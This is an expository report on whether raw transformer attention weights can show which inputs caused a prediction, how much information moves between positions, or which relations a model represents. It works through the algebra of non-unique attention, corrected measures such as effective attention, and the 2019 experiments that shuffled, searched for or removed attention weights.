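# Are raw attention weights valid evidence about what happens inside a transformer?

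## What an attention weight is and what it is taken to show

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens. The tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, but they can also be patches of an image or the genes active in a cell. In every layer, the network computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each token position draws on each of the others. Anyone with access to the model can display these weights as a coloured grid. For about a decade, researchers have used such grids as evidence of what a model used to reach its output or what it has learned about its input.

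Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and discussed sample attention patterns in an appendix. Raw attention weights are the weights as the model computes them, with no correction or filtering. How well they alone can support a claim about what happened inside the model depends a good deal on the claim, and people often switch between claims without noticing.

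### How a layer computes its weights

The network begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum of the original token vector and all the layer outputs so far the residual stream. Each layer also takes its input from this stream. A layer has two parts, a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, and attention. Attention is the only place where information moves from one position to another, which is a large part of why its weights look so informative.

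The attention part consists of heads, parallel units with separate learned parameters. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight in each attention layer. Within a head, three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value vector. The score of position *i* for position *j* is the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key (the division keeps very large scores from stalling training). A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares:

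$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*. The weights of one head on one input form a square table called the attention map. Row *i* contains the weights from position *i*, which always sum to 1.

Suppose that, in one head, the position of "baked" in the input "She baked cake" has a score of 4 for "cake" and 1 each for "She" and itself. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.72 and 2.72, which add up to 60.0, so the weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Scores of 14, 11 and 11 would give the same weights, because only the differences between scores matter. Adding a fourth token with a score of 4 would cut the weight on "cake" to about 0.48, even if the score for "cake" stayed at 4.

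The head then uses the weights to add up value vectors, and a further learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$, maps the sum back to the size of the residual stream:

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad o_i = W_O\, r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O v_j$$

The sum for "baked" is 0.91 times the value vector of "cake", plus 0.045 times each of the other two value vectors. The layer adds the projected result to the residual stream at "baked", along with the outputs of the other heads. So when "baked" attends to "cake", information moves from "cake" to "baked".

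Queries and keys determine the attention weights, which set where a head takes information from, while value vectors and the output projection determine what the weights multiply, and therefore what the head takes and writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are completely separable. An attention map shows only where the head takes information from.

### Three claims

Suppose that a classifier labels the sentence as being about food, and someone points to the 0.91 as evidence. Evidence of what? There are at least three candidates:

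- (a) High attention shows which inputs caused the prediction. The model chose the label because of "cake".
- (b) High attention shows how much information passes between two positions in one layer. A lot of it moved from "cake" to "baked".
- (c) A pattern of attention shows that the model represents a relation. This head links verbs to their objects.

Claim (a) is the one most people want. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) states the assumption behind it, that inputs with high weights "are responsible for model outputs", and *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) describes much the same assumption as common. For the claim to be true, deleting or changing "cake" would have to change the prediction, and changes to high-weight tokens would have to affect it more than changes to low-weight ones. In a deep model, what a head picks up in one layer also has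 to survive the later layers and reach the output. Tokens with low weights in that head must not have a large influence by another route, and each position must continue to represent its token.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) examined that last condition in *LLMs Explain't*. They traced the vector at each position through the layers and found that by the middle of the network it had become substantially less similar to the original token vector. This does not refute claim (a), because a vector can change a great deal and still identify its word. But it does mean that a weight on the seventh position in a middle layer is a weight on a mixture of several tokens, so calling it attention to the seventh word needs justification.

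Claim (b) is closest to the formula, since the weight does scale what one position receives from another. But the amount that arrives is the weight times the transformed value vector $W_O v_j$, so the claim holds only where those vectors have similar lengths or where someone has measured them. The best-known reason for doubt is attention sinks, which are tokens that receive large weights regardless of their meaning. Several corrected measures take the value vectors into account. Even where (b) holds, it covers only one head in one layer and leaves out everything already in the residual stream at "baked".

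Claim (c) is about many inputs, whereas the other two can be about one. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount early work on BERT, a language model from Google, which found heads that link verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake". One such pair proves very little, because a simple rule such as "attend to the next word" also gets "baked cake" right. The head would have to link verbs to objects across many sentences, and do it better than such a rule. "Represents" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an observer can recover the relation from the map, or that the model uses the relation in its computation. In the second, stronger sense, disabling the head should damage whatever depends on the relation. Inspecting maps by eye is no substitute for either test. When Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled the token vectors, added noise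 to the scores or swapped positions, the maps still appeared linguistically structured.

None of these claims implies the others. A head may move a lot of information that later layers don't use, which makes (b) true and (a) false. A head may reliably track verbs and objects in a model whose food label depends on something else. If the model makes its prediction at the position of "cake", that word can determine the label through its own residual stream even if every other position gives it almost no attention.

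### Faithfulness, plausibility and the tools of testing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation: faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An attention map that highlights "waste" in a hostile film review is plausible, but whether it is faithful depends on what the network did. People cannot judge that by looking at the map because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they would not need the explanation if they already understood the model.

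Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical system to show that an explanation can be convincing and useful even if it has nothing to do with how the model works. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the outputs with convincing explanations, which would be the correct ones.

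Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim that some inputs mattered more than others. If the claim is right, erasing the highest-ranked inputs should change the model's decision. Attention weights must pass the same test, even though they are part of the model. They also object to yes-or-no verdicts. An explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. That seems the right standard for attention, since under a yes-or-no standard, a few counterexamples would end the inquiry.

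Many tests of these claims rely on ablation, which means removing or zeroing part of the model or the input and seeing what changes. Kadem and Zheng describe two ways to ablate a head. An experimenter can set its output to zero or replace it with the head's average output over a dataset. Using the average makes it less likely that the rest of the network receives something it would never receive in normal operation. Because ablation intervenes on the model, it can support causal conclusions that an attention map alone cannot. However, if two heads do the same job, removing them one at a time will make both appear dispensable.

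An attribution method scores how much each input contributed to an output. Gradient methods use the rate at which the output changes as a token's vector changes. Perturbation methods, such as LIME, alter the input many times and record how the output changes. People also use attention weights for attribution, but the results can differ from those of other methods. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) gives an example from a sentiment classifier in which every method marked the word "questionable" as highly significant, but only attention ranked "popular" highest. Only LIME and one gradient method showed that "questionable" counted against a positive verdict. Attention weights could not have shown this because they are never negative.

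Lopardo and colleagues had to combine several heads to get one score per word, which they did once with the mean and once with the maximum. This is a form of preprocessing, which covers any filtering, rescaling, averaging or correction of attention before analysis. If one head gives "cake" a weight of 0.91 and another gives it 0.05, the average is 0.48, which is far from both weights. Abdelhalim and colleagues, who set out to copy standard practice, collected both raw maps and maps averaged across heads, layers or both. A finding about averaged maps is not a finding about raw attention, and a different average might not reproduce it.

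### Three kinds of model

The evidence comes from three kinds of model, and a result from one does not transfer to the others for free.

Much of the early evidence came from recurrent classifiers. In the main version that Jain and Wallace tested, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces one vector for each word. A single attention layer combines those vectors into a weighted sum, and an output layer turns the sum into a prediction. Everything the output layer receives has passed through the attention weights, because there is no residual stream to bypass them. This should make the setting the most favorable one for claim (a), but the recurrent network has already mixed each word's vector with its neighbours', so a weight on "waste" is partly a weight on the words around it. These classifiers also produce only one row of weights per input, whereas a transformer head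 produces a full map, so they provide little evidence about claim (c).

BERT-type encoders are transformers in which every position can attend to every other, and they are trained to fill in hidden words. For classification, such a model usually bases its prediction on the vector at a special token at the front of the input, so analysts interested in claim (a) look at that token's row of attention weights. The simplified model of Lopardo and colleagues has one layer, with one such row per head. Standard-size BERT has 144 heads spread over many layers, and therefore 144 such rows. In the later layers, these weights apply to vectors that already mix information from different positions.

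Decoder language models, such as GPT-3 and the chat systems that came after it, predict the next token. A mask sets the score for every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. In the worked example, "baked" could not attend to "cake", and its weights would be 0.5 on "She" and 0.5 on itself. "She" would give itself a weight of 1 in every head, whatever the word, because the mask leaves it no other position to attend to. The mask also makes decoder attention maps lopsided, since every later position can attend to the first one and hardly any can attend to the last few. Large decoders also produce a great many maps, since a model like GPT-3 has 96 layers.

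### Current uses

Attention weights are still widely used to debug and analyse models despite the debate, as Mondal and Jagtap (2026) observe in *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review of how far transformers can be relied on. For example, *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses attention to image tokens to diagnose whether a model draws on the picture while it reasons. It reports that models whose visual attention peaks mainly at the answer tend to reason less well, and therefore aims to keep visual attention up throughout. The measurement is of type (b), or close to it, but the conclusion that weak use of visual evidence underlies the failures leans towards (a).

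*Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (2026) studied LLaGA and GraphGPT, two language models that receive a graph as special tokens beside the text. It allows a rough check on attention weights because it measured them and also tested the same models in another way. The paper averaged attention over heads and over groups of layers, and found that both models gave the graph tokens "non-trivial attention", which it takes to suggest that the models do not ignore them. A separate experiment corrupted the structure of the graphs. LLaGA's overall accuracy fell from 89.8% to 54.4%, while GraphGPT's went from 49.7% to 50.7%. The paper concludes that GraphGPT relies mainly on the text.

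This is not a clean refutation, because the two experiments used partly different datasets and GraphGPT may use graph tokens for the text-derived information they also carry. Still, the averaged attention did not show that one model depended heavily on graph structure and the other hardly at all.

In biology the usual reading is claim (c). *PanFoMa* (2025) presents a model of cancer cells and infers from its attention which genes regulate which. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested this kind of inference on two other models, Geneformer and scGPT. The evaluation included 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests, according to a companion paper, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026). Attention followed co-expression, the tendency of genes to be active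 together, and added nothing specific about regulation. Trivial baselines that scored single genes did better, and ablating the supposedly regulatory heads had no effect on behaviour. The attention maps did contain a real pattern, but it reflected co-expression rather than regulation, and the maps alone would not have revealed the difference.

Other biologists report better results or draw weaker conclusions from the weights. *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* (Jabeen and Ben-Hur, 2026) finds that attention maps can help predict which proteins bind to DNA cooperatively, and that adding an entropy term produces sparse, high-precision maps. *ADInteractome*, a method for finding gene interactions in Alzheimer's disease, uses attention only to rank candidates and checks the ranking against outside biological data. It does not treat a single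 raw weight as direct evidence of a molecular interaction.

### The order of the evidence

This report begins with the mathematics, because the formula settles some questions about the three claims without experiments. It then turns to experiments that alter the weights and observe the prediction, which set off a dispute in 2019. Jain and Wallace denied that attention explains predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Comparisons with gradients, deletion tests and human judgement bear on the same claim, (a). Attention sinks and corrected measures matter most for (b), and searches for grammar in attention maps matter most for (c). Preprocessing affects all three, because an analyst who drops the first token or averages the heads may reach a different answer from the same model. The report then covers interventions on heads, which test causally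 what the maps can only suggest.

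## What the mathematics of attention allows one to infer

One can show with algebra alone that, for long inputs, different attention maps can produce the same output. Anyone who explains an output by pointing to an attention map is therefore wrong to assume that a different map would have gone with a different output.

### Different weights, same output

Take one head at one position, with three tokens to draw on, and shrink each value vector to a single number: 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give an output of 2. So do weights of 0, 1 and 0. In the first case the head ignores the middle token and in the second it uses nothing else, yet the rest of the network receives the same number. (Softmax never produces an exact zero, but 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 make the same point.)

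Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that other weights give the same output whenever the sequence is long enough compared with the head dimension $d_v$, the number of entries in a value vector. Stack the transformed value vectors $W_O v_j$ of all $n$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $T$, and write the weights of one position as a row $a$. The head's output at that position is then $aT$. At most $d_v$ rows of $T$ can be linearly independent, because each is $W_O$ applied to a vector with $d_v$ entries. If $n$ is larger than $d_v$, some non-zero row $x$ satisfies $xT = 0$, so $a + x$ gives exactly the same output as $a$.

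The new weights must also be non-negative and sum to 1. They sum to 1 only if the entries of $x$ sum to 0, which removes one more dimension and leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions in which the weights can change. Every softmax weight is positive, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps the weights non-negative. In the toy case, the only available direction is (1, −2, 1).

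BERT's heads have a dimension of 64, so for any input of 66 tokens or more, different attention weights can produce the same head output. In a decoder, this depends on how many tokens a position can attend to. With a head dimension of 128, the last position of a 10,000-token prompt has at least 9,871 independent directions in which its attention weights can change without changing the head's output.

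A very high attention weight can change a lot without changing the output if a blend of the other tokens' value vectors can replace that token's own. Otherwise, it can change only slightly. For example, if the token with value 1 has a weight of 0.98 and the other two have 0.01 each, its weight can only range from 0.97 to 0.985, and every alternative map looks much the same. If the middle token has the 0.98 instead, the weights can move to 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

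Given its parameters and an input, a transformer still computes exactly one attention map, but that map cannot be inferred from the output. This undermines a kind of explanation described by Naim and Asher (2024) in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, that the prediction would have been different if the attention had been different. They add that this may be harmless in some classification tasks. For example, a film review can contain several passages that would each justify a favourable verdict, and high attention to any of them would be enough.

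### Removing the part that has no effect

The proof also suggests a repair. Brunner and colleagues split each row of weights into a part that $T$ maps to zero and a part at right angles to it:

$$a = a^{\parallel} + a^{\perp}, \qquad a^{\parallel}T = 0, \qquad aT = a^{\perp}T$$

They call $a^{\perp}$ effective attention. It produces the whole output, and two sets of weights with the same output always have the same effective attention. In the toy case, (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both have the effective attention (1/7, 2/7, 3/7), which also gives an output of 2.

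The shares in that result add up to 6/7 rather than 1, and with other values some could be negative. A more serious problem is that when the head puts all its weight on the middle token, effective attention gives the largest share to the third token, which had zero weight. This happens because effective attention is the set of coefficients with the smallest sum of squares that reproduces the output, so it depends only on the output and the value vectors. It can show that a feature of a raw attention map made no difference to the output, but it is a poor guide to which tokens the head drew information from.

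Using value vectors with only one number exaggerates the problem. If the sequence is no longer than the head dimension and the value vectors are linearly independent, effective and raw attention are the same. Brunner and colleagues found that the correlation between the two in BERT falls as inputs grow beyond 64 tokens, and using effective attention instead of raw attention changes some published interpretations of BERT's attention maps.

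Naim and Asher object that shares are hard to interpret if they can be negative and don't sum to 1. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only the components of the weights that both sum to zero and leave the output unchanged. The result always sums to 1, and both toy maps become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Their proof that it can never be negative is wrong. With values 1, 2 and 3 and weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, efficient attention comes to about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. So neither correction guarantees weights that can be read as shares.

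### Could the model have produced the other weights?

A good reply to the non-uniqueness proof is that a head must compute its weights from queries and keys, whereas the proof considers only which weights would give the same output from the value vectors. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that this limits the possible weights. Each score is a dot product of two vectors with $d_k$ entries, so the matrix of scores for a whole input has rank at most $d_k$, meaning that all its rows are linear combinations of at most $d_k$ rows. The head cannot compute an alternative map that needs scores of higher rank.

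To test this, they trained a one-layer classifier on IMDB film reviews and sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review they built 1,000 alternative attention maps that satisfied all of Brunner's conditions, then inverted the softmax to find the lowest-rank score matrix that could have produced each map. All of these matrices had full rank, which exceeds the head's limit of 64, so the head could not have produced any of the alternatives.

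The experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Bhardwaj and colleagues drew the rows of each alternative map independently of one another. Maps built that way almost always have full rank, whether or not low-rank solutions exist. They don't claim that none exists. They prove that low-rank solutions do exist for scores before the softmax, and they still describe attention weights as prone to non-uniqueness.

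Counting is more informative than sampling here. A score table of rank 64 for $n$ tokens has $128n - 4{,}096$ free numbers, and keeping the head's output the same at every position imposes $64n$ conditions. For 100 tokens, that is 8,704 free numbers and 6,400 conditions, a surplus of 2,304. A hundred of these may only add a constant to a row, which has no effect after softmax, but about 2,200 remain. So there should be families of alternative maps within the rank limit, provided that the queries and keys at every position can vary. If the keys stay fixed and only one position's query can change, there are 64 free numbers and 64 conditions, and even a small change in the query will normally change the output. The reply is therefore strong for a single row, such as the row of the special token that a BERT classifier uses, and much weaker for a complete map.

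With trained parameters and a given input, a head produces only one attention map. Any other map it "could have produced" must come from a head with different parameters or from an experimenter who overwrites the attention weights by hand, and the experimenter doesn't have to respect the rank limit.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also show that a designer can avoid most of the problem. They enlarged the value vectors from 64 entries to 512 and added the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. On IMDB reviews, the value vectors then stayed independent up to about 380 tokens, which makes the weights unique up to that length. With the usual key size of 64, accuracy on IMDB was 87.7%, against 80.3% for the standard design. The larger value vectors add parameters, which may explain the gain. The models were also small one-layer classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about how the change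 would affect a large language model.

### Where a head takes from and what it passes on

Even if the weights were unique, they would show only where a head takes information from, not what it passes on. Elhage and colleagues separate the two with a thought experiment. They imagine running a model that has attention layers but no feed-forward layers, recording all its attention maps, and then running it again with those maps held fixed. In the second run, the model's output is a linear function of its input tokens, and the fixed maps contain everything that the queries and keys contributed. Everything else about the output comes from matrices that the maps don't show.

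Equal weights on two different tokens can therefore have opposite effects on the output. In a one-layer model, however, equal weights from the same head on the same token must have the same effect, whichever position attends to it. Elhage and colleagues use this to explain an error. If a single head attending to "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

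Finding out what a head passes on requires examining its value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues did this for a one-layer model with 12 heads and found that 10 of them mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token made the model more likely to predict that same token next. They also saw hints of heads that attend mostly to the current position and write back roughly the negative of what they read, which may delete information. An attention map would show only that such a head attends mostly to the current token.

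The separation is exact within a head, but the head still depends on earlier layers. In a model with two or more layers, earlier heads alter the residual stream from which later heads compute their queries, keys and values. The changes to values cause the most trouble for anyone reading attention maps. If one head moves information from "cake" to "baked", and a head in the next layer moves it from "baked" to the end of the sentence, then "cake" has influenced the final position even though that position never attended to it. The algebra understates how much a map omits, because it leaves out feed-forward layers and simplifies layer normalisation, both of which make a real transformer less linear than the analysis assumes.

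### Positions that no longer hold one word

Such relays gradually mix information from other words into the vector at the position of "baked". The mathematics shows that this mixing can happen, but one has to measure how much occurs. Brunner and colleagues passed 408 examples, averaging 58 tokens, through the 12 layers of BERT. For each position and layer, they calculated how strongly the vector there would respond to a small change in each input token, and converted the responses into shares that sum to 1.

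| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After a single layer, more than two thirds of a typical position's sensitivity is already to other tokens. But the token's own share of 10.7% is still about six times an equal share among 58 tokens. Close neighbours account for a disproportionate part of the rest at every depth, although the share from distant tokens grows in the later layers.

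In a second test, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn each position's vector back into the vector of its input token, then checked which token of the same input was nearest. Even in the last layer, this picked the right token 93% of the time. This result doesn't contradict the first, since a vector can clearly identify its word while most of its content comes from elsewhere. For the same reason, it is compatible with the drift away from the original token that Abdelhalim and colleagues measured.

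The percentages are rough because they measure sensitivity to small changes, not a quantity of information, and they describe BERT rather than transformers in general. Still, they show that a line between two words on a late-layer map does not represent an exchange of information between those two words alone.

### Attention, gradients and LIME in a one-layer model

All these complications make it hard to say what the right explanation of a prediction would be, and so how far attention misses it. Lopardo and colleagues get round this by studying a classifier simple enough to solve on paper. It has one attention layer with $K$ heads, no residual connection and no feed-forward layer. Only the weights from the special classification token matter. Each head adds up its value vectors, a final linear layer $W_\ell$ turns each sum into a number, and the model averages over heads. Writing $\alpha_t$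 for the weight on token $t$ and $c_t = W_\ell v_t$ for what that token would contribute per unit of weight, the score is

$$f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_t \alpha_t^{(i)} c_t^{(i)}$$

A positive score means a positive review. An explanation based on attention takes the mean or the maximum of $\alpha_t$ over the heads and ignores $c_t$, so it must fail in some cases. For example, if two heads attend strongly to a word but have opposite values of $c_t$, their contributions cancel, while the word's average attention stays high.

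For the gradient, Lopardo and colleagues derive an exact expression. With a single head, it is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\left[\,W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{c_t - f}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_k^\top q\,\right]$$

where $e_t$ is the token's input vector, $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, and $q$ is the query of the classification token. The first term covers the change in what the token supplies, and the second covers the change in its attention weight. The whole expression is proportional to $\alpha_t$, and the first term in the brackets is the same for every token. So when a token's value vector is close to the weighted average, the second term vanishes and the size of the gradient is simply the attention weight times a constant. Some correlation between attention and gradients is therefore built into the formula, at least in this model, and is not independent confirmation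 that attention is right.

LIME works by replacing random sets of words with a placeholder and fitting a linear model to the resulting scores. For long documents without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues approximate its coefficient for a word at position $t$ as

$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\alpha_t^{(i)} c_t^{(i)} - \alpha_{h,t}^{(i)} c_{h,t}^{(i)}\right)$$

where $h$ marks the placeholder. LIME thus compares what the word supplies with what the placeholder would supply in its place. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that if $c_t$ is zero, the word's attention weight makes no difference to its coefficient, which they regard as a point in LIME's favour.

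The formula matched LIME's actual output well on film reviews, but it leaves something out. Suppose that $c$ equals 1 for every word and for the placeholder. The score is then 1 whatever LIME removes, so all its coefficients must be zero, yet the formula gives a non-zero value wherever a word and the placeholder receive different weights. The missing element is the softmax, which hands a removed word's share to the words that remain. With one head, the exact difference that a token makes, compared with masking it out, is

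$$f - f_{\text{without } t} = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(c_t - f)$$

Consider three words from an invented review with a score of 0.5:

| Word | Attention weight | $c_t$ | Amount supplied, $\alpha_t c_t$ | Difference made to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| charming | 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| dull | 0.02 | −4 | −0.08 | −0.09 |

The attention weights rank the words in exactly the wrong order, but "film" still matters. It supplies nothing itself, yet it lowers the score by taking weight that other words would have had. A token can therefore affect the score through its attention weight alone.

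In this model, attention agrees with the difference a word makes only when $c_t - f$ is about the same for all the words in question. The two can disagree when some words raise the output and others lower it, when a heavily weighted word has a typical value of $c_t$, or when the heads' contributions cancel out. The formulas don't apply to deeper networks, but there is little reason to expect better agreement there. For one negative review in a six-layer classifier, Lopardo and colleagues report a correlation of −0.42 between average first-layer attention and LIME's coefficients, which rose to 0.67 when the coefficients' signs were ignored. One review proves little, but the result fits the idea that attention can pick out influential words without showing whether they raise or lower the output.

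### Consequences for the three claims

Claim (a), that high attention shows which inputs caused the prediction, gets the least support. Even in the one-layer classifier, which has no later layers to discard information and no residual stream to carry it around the attention weights, the weight is only one factor in a word's effect. Non-uniqueness is a separate problem for long inputs, since a quite different map could have accompanied the same prediction. Attention may still be a good guide to causes in a particular model, but whether it is depends on facts about the value vectors that the map doesn't contain.

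Non-uniqueness weakens claim (b), about how much information passes between two positions, less than one might expect. When the weights are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the head takes its input from the first and third positions, even if attending only to the second would have given the same result. The amount each position contributes also depends on the length of its transformed value vector, which norm-weighted attention is meant to account for. Because earlier layers mix information across positions, the claim applies only to positions, not to the words originally there. To draw conclusions about words, an analyst has to trace the flow through those layers, which is the aim of attention rollout.

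Claim (c), that a pattern of attention shows that the model represents a relation, can hold in the weaker sense without holding in the stronger one. If a head reliably links verbs to their objects, an observer can recover that relation from its maps, and no alternative set of weights changes this. Queries and keys produce the pattern, so the map is the right place to look for what the head selects. The stronger sense requires the model to use the relation, and a pattern that lies entirely in the part of the weights that $T$ maps to zero cannot affect anything downstream.

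## Experiments that change attention weights and watch the prediction

The algebra shows that other attention weights could have produced the same output, but it doesn't show how much a trained model's prediction depends on its actual weights. The direct way to test this is to change the attention weights, run the rest of the network as usual and see whether the prediction changes. Several groups did this in 2019, mostly on small text classifiers with one attention layer. Their results mostly agree, but they drew opposing conclusions from them.

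### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should give different predictions. They tested both ideas on recurrent classifiers (bidirectional LSTMs) for film reviews, tweets about drug reactions, newsgroup posts, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also tested question answering and natural language inference, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

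They compared the attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other, leave-one-out, was how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for leave-one-out. A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. The averages for gradients ranged from about 0.1 on newsgroup posts to 0.47 on one class of discharge summaries.

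Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. Jain and Wallace concede that a long tail of irrelevant words adds noise to τ, and that attention might agree better with the other two measures on the top few words alone. But the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out.

When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. They suspect the correlation was lower with the recurrent network because it mixes information from different words. Part of the increase, though, follows mathematically from the simpler encoder, for the same reason as in the one-layer classifier of Lopardo and colleagues.

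"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether different weights give different predictions by shuffling each input's attention weights 100 times, keeping everything else fixed, and recording the median change in the output. For many inputs the output barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. The main exception was discharge summaries that the model labelled as diabetic. A few words in those summaries strongly indicate the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction a lot.

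They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. Given the original weights $\hat\alpha$ and output $\hat y$, the search looks for $k$ alternatives that maximise

$$\sum_{i}\mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}[\hat y^{(i)},\hat y]\le\epsilon$$

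JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap at all. If two words have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping the weights gives a JSD of 0.37. The second sum keeps the alternatives different from one another. TVD, total variation distance, measures the change in the predicted probabilities. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering.

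For many inputs, the search got close to the 0.69 limit. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the adversarial ones favoured "was", but in both cases the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

That doesn't quite follow, since in a recurrent network the vector at "was" may carry information from "waste". The tolerance is also loose for a review already at 0.01, because any change that pushes the prediction further toward negative stays within the limit, however much the underlying score moves.

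### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith removed weights instead of rearranging them. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions by topic, and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating, into five or ten classes. Some applied attention directly to words, while others applied it to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. To remove a weight, Serrano and Smith set it to zero in the final attention layer and rescaled the others to sum to 1. Without the rescaling, the layer's output would shrink in a way that did not happen in training.

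This is an easier test for attention than Jain and Wallace's. It checks only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, not whether each vector still represents its word.

Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output distribution more than removing a random item. When it didn't, the two items usually had similar weights. But the difference between the two effects was often tiny, even when the weights were 0.4 apart. In the recurrent models with sentence-level attention, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of documents, although these models typically spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer.

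Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence for a class is often spread through a document, so that any of several sentences would be enough to identify it. Removing an item matters only if its vector differs from the weighted average, according to the formula for masking out a token. If a recurrent network has spread the same evidence over every sentence, all the vectors are close to that average, so removing even an item with a weight of 0.5 has little effect on the prediction. Shuffling the weights would have little effect for the same reason.

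They also removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking of importance should need few removals. They compared four rankings: by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, and at random. Ranking by attention often needed fewer removals than random order. But in all 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In ten of those models, it needed fewer for more than half of the documents.

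The comparison slightly favours gradients because, unlike attention weights, they have a sign. An item with a high attention weight may support a rival class, so removing it strengthens the original decision and delays the change. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that they defined importance only in terms of the winning class, and that attention might do better at finding items that push towards any class.

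The more troubling finding is that the decision changed late under every ranking. In several cases, the median document kept its class until all or nearly all the attention weights were removed, even excluding documents whose class never changed. Models with word-level attention often had hundreds of weights to remove. A person who reads only the few brightest words on an attention map of this kind would miss most of what supported the decision.

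The encoder made a large difference here too. A convolutional encoder, which mixes each word with only two neighbours on either side, needed far fewer removals than a recurrent one. With no encoder, the number dropped further, and attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. So the weights worked best when each vector still represented a single word, whereas the vectors in a deep transformer are heavily mixed, as the measurements on BERT showed.

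### Weights that a model computes for itself

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace reported but rejected their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and picked new weights separately for every input. The average IMDB review in their data has 179 tokens, and a binary classifier reduces these to a single number, so a search for different weights that give the same prediction can hardly fail. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that alternative weights are a serious rival explanation only if a model produces them itself, across the whole dataset.

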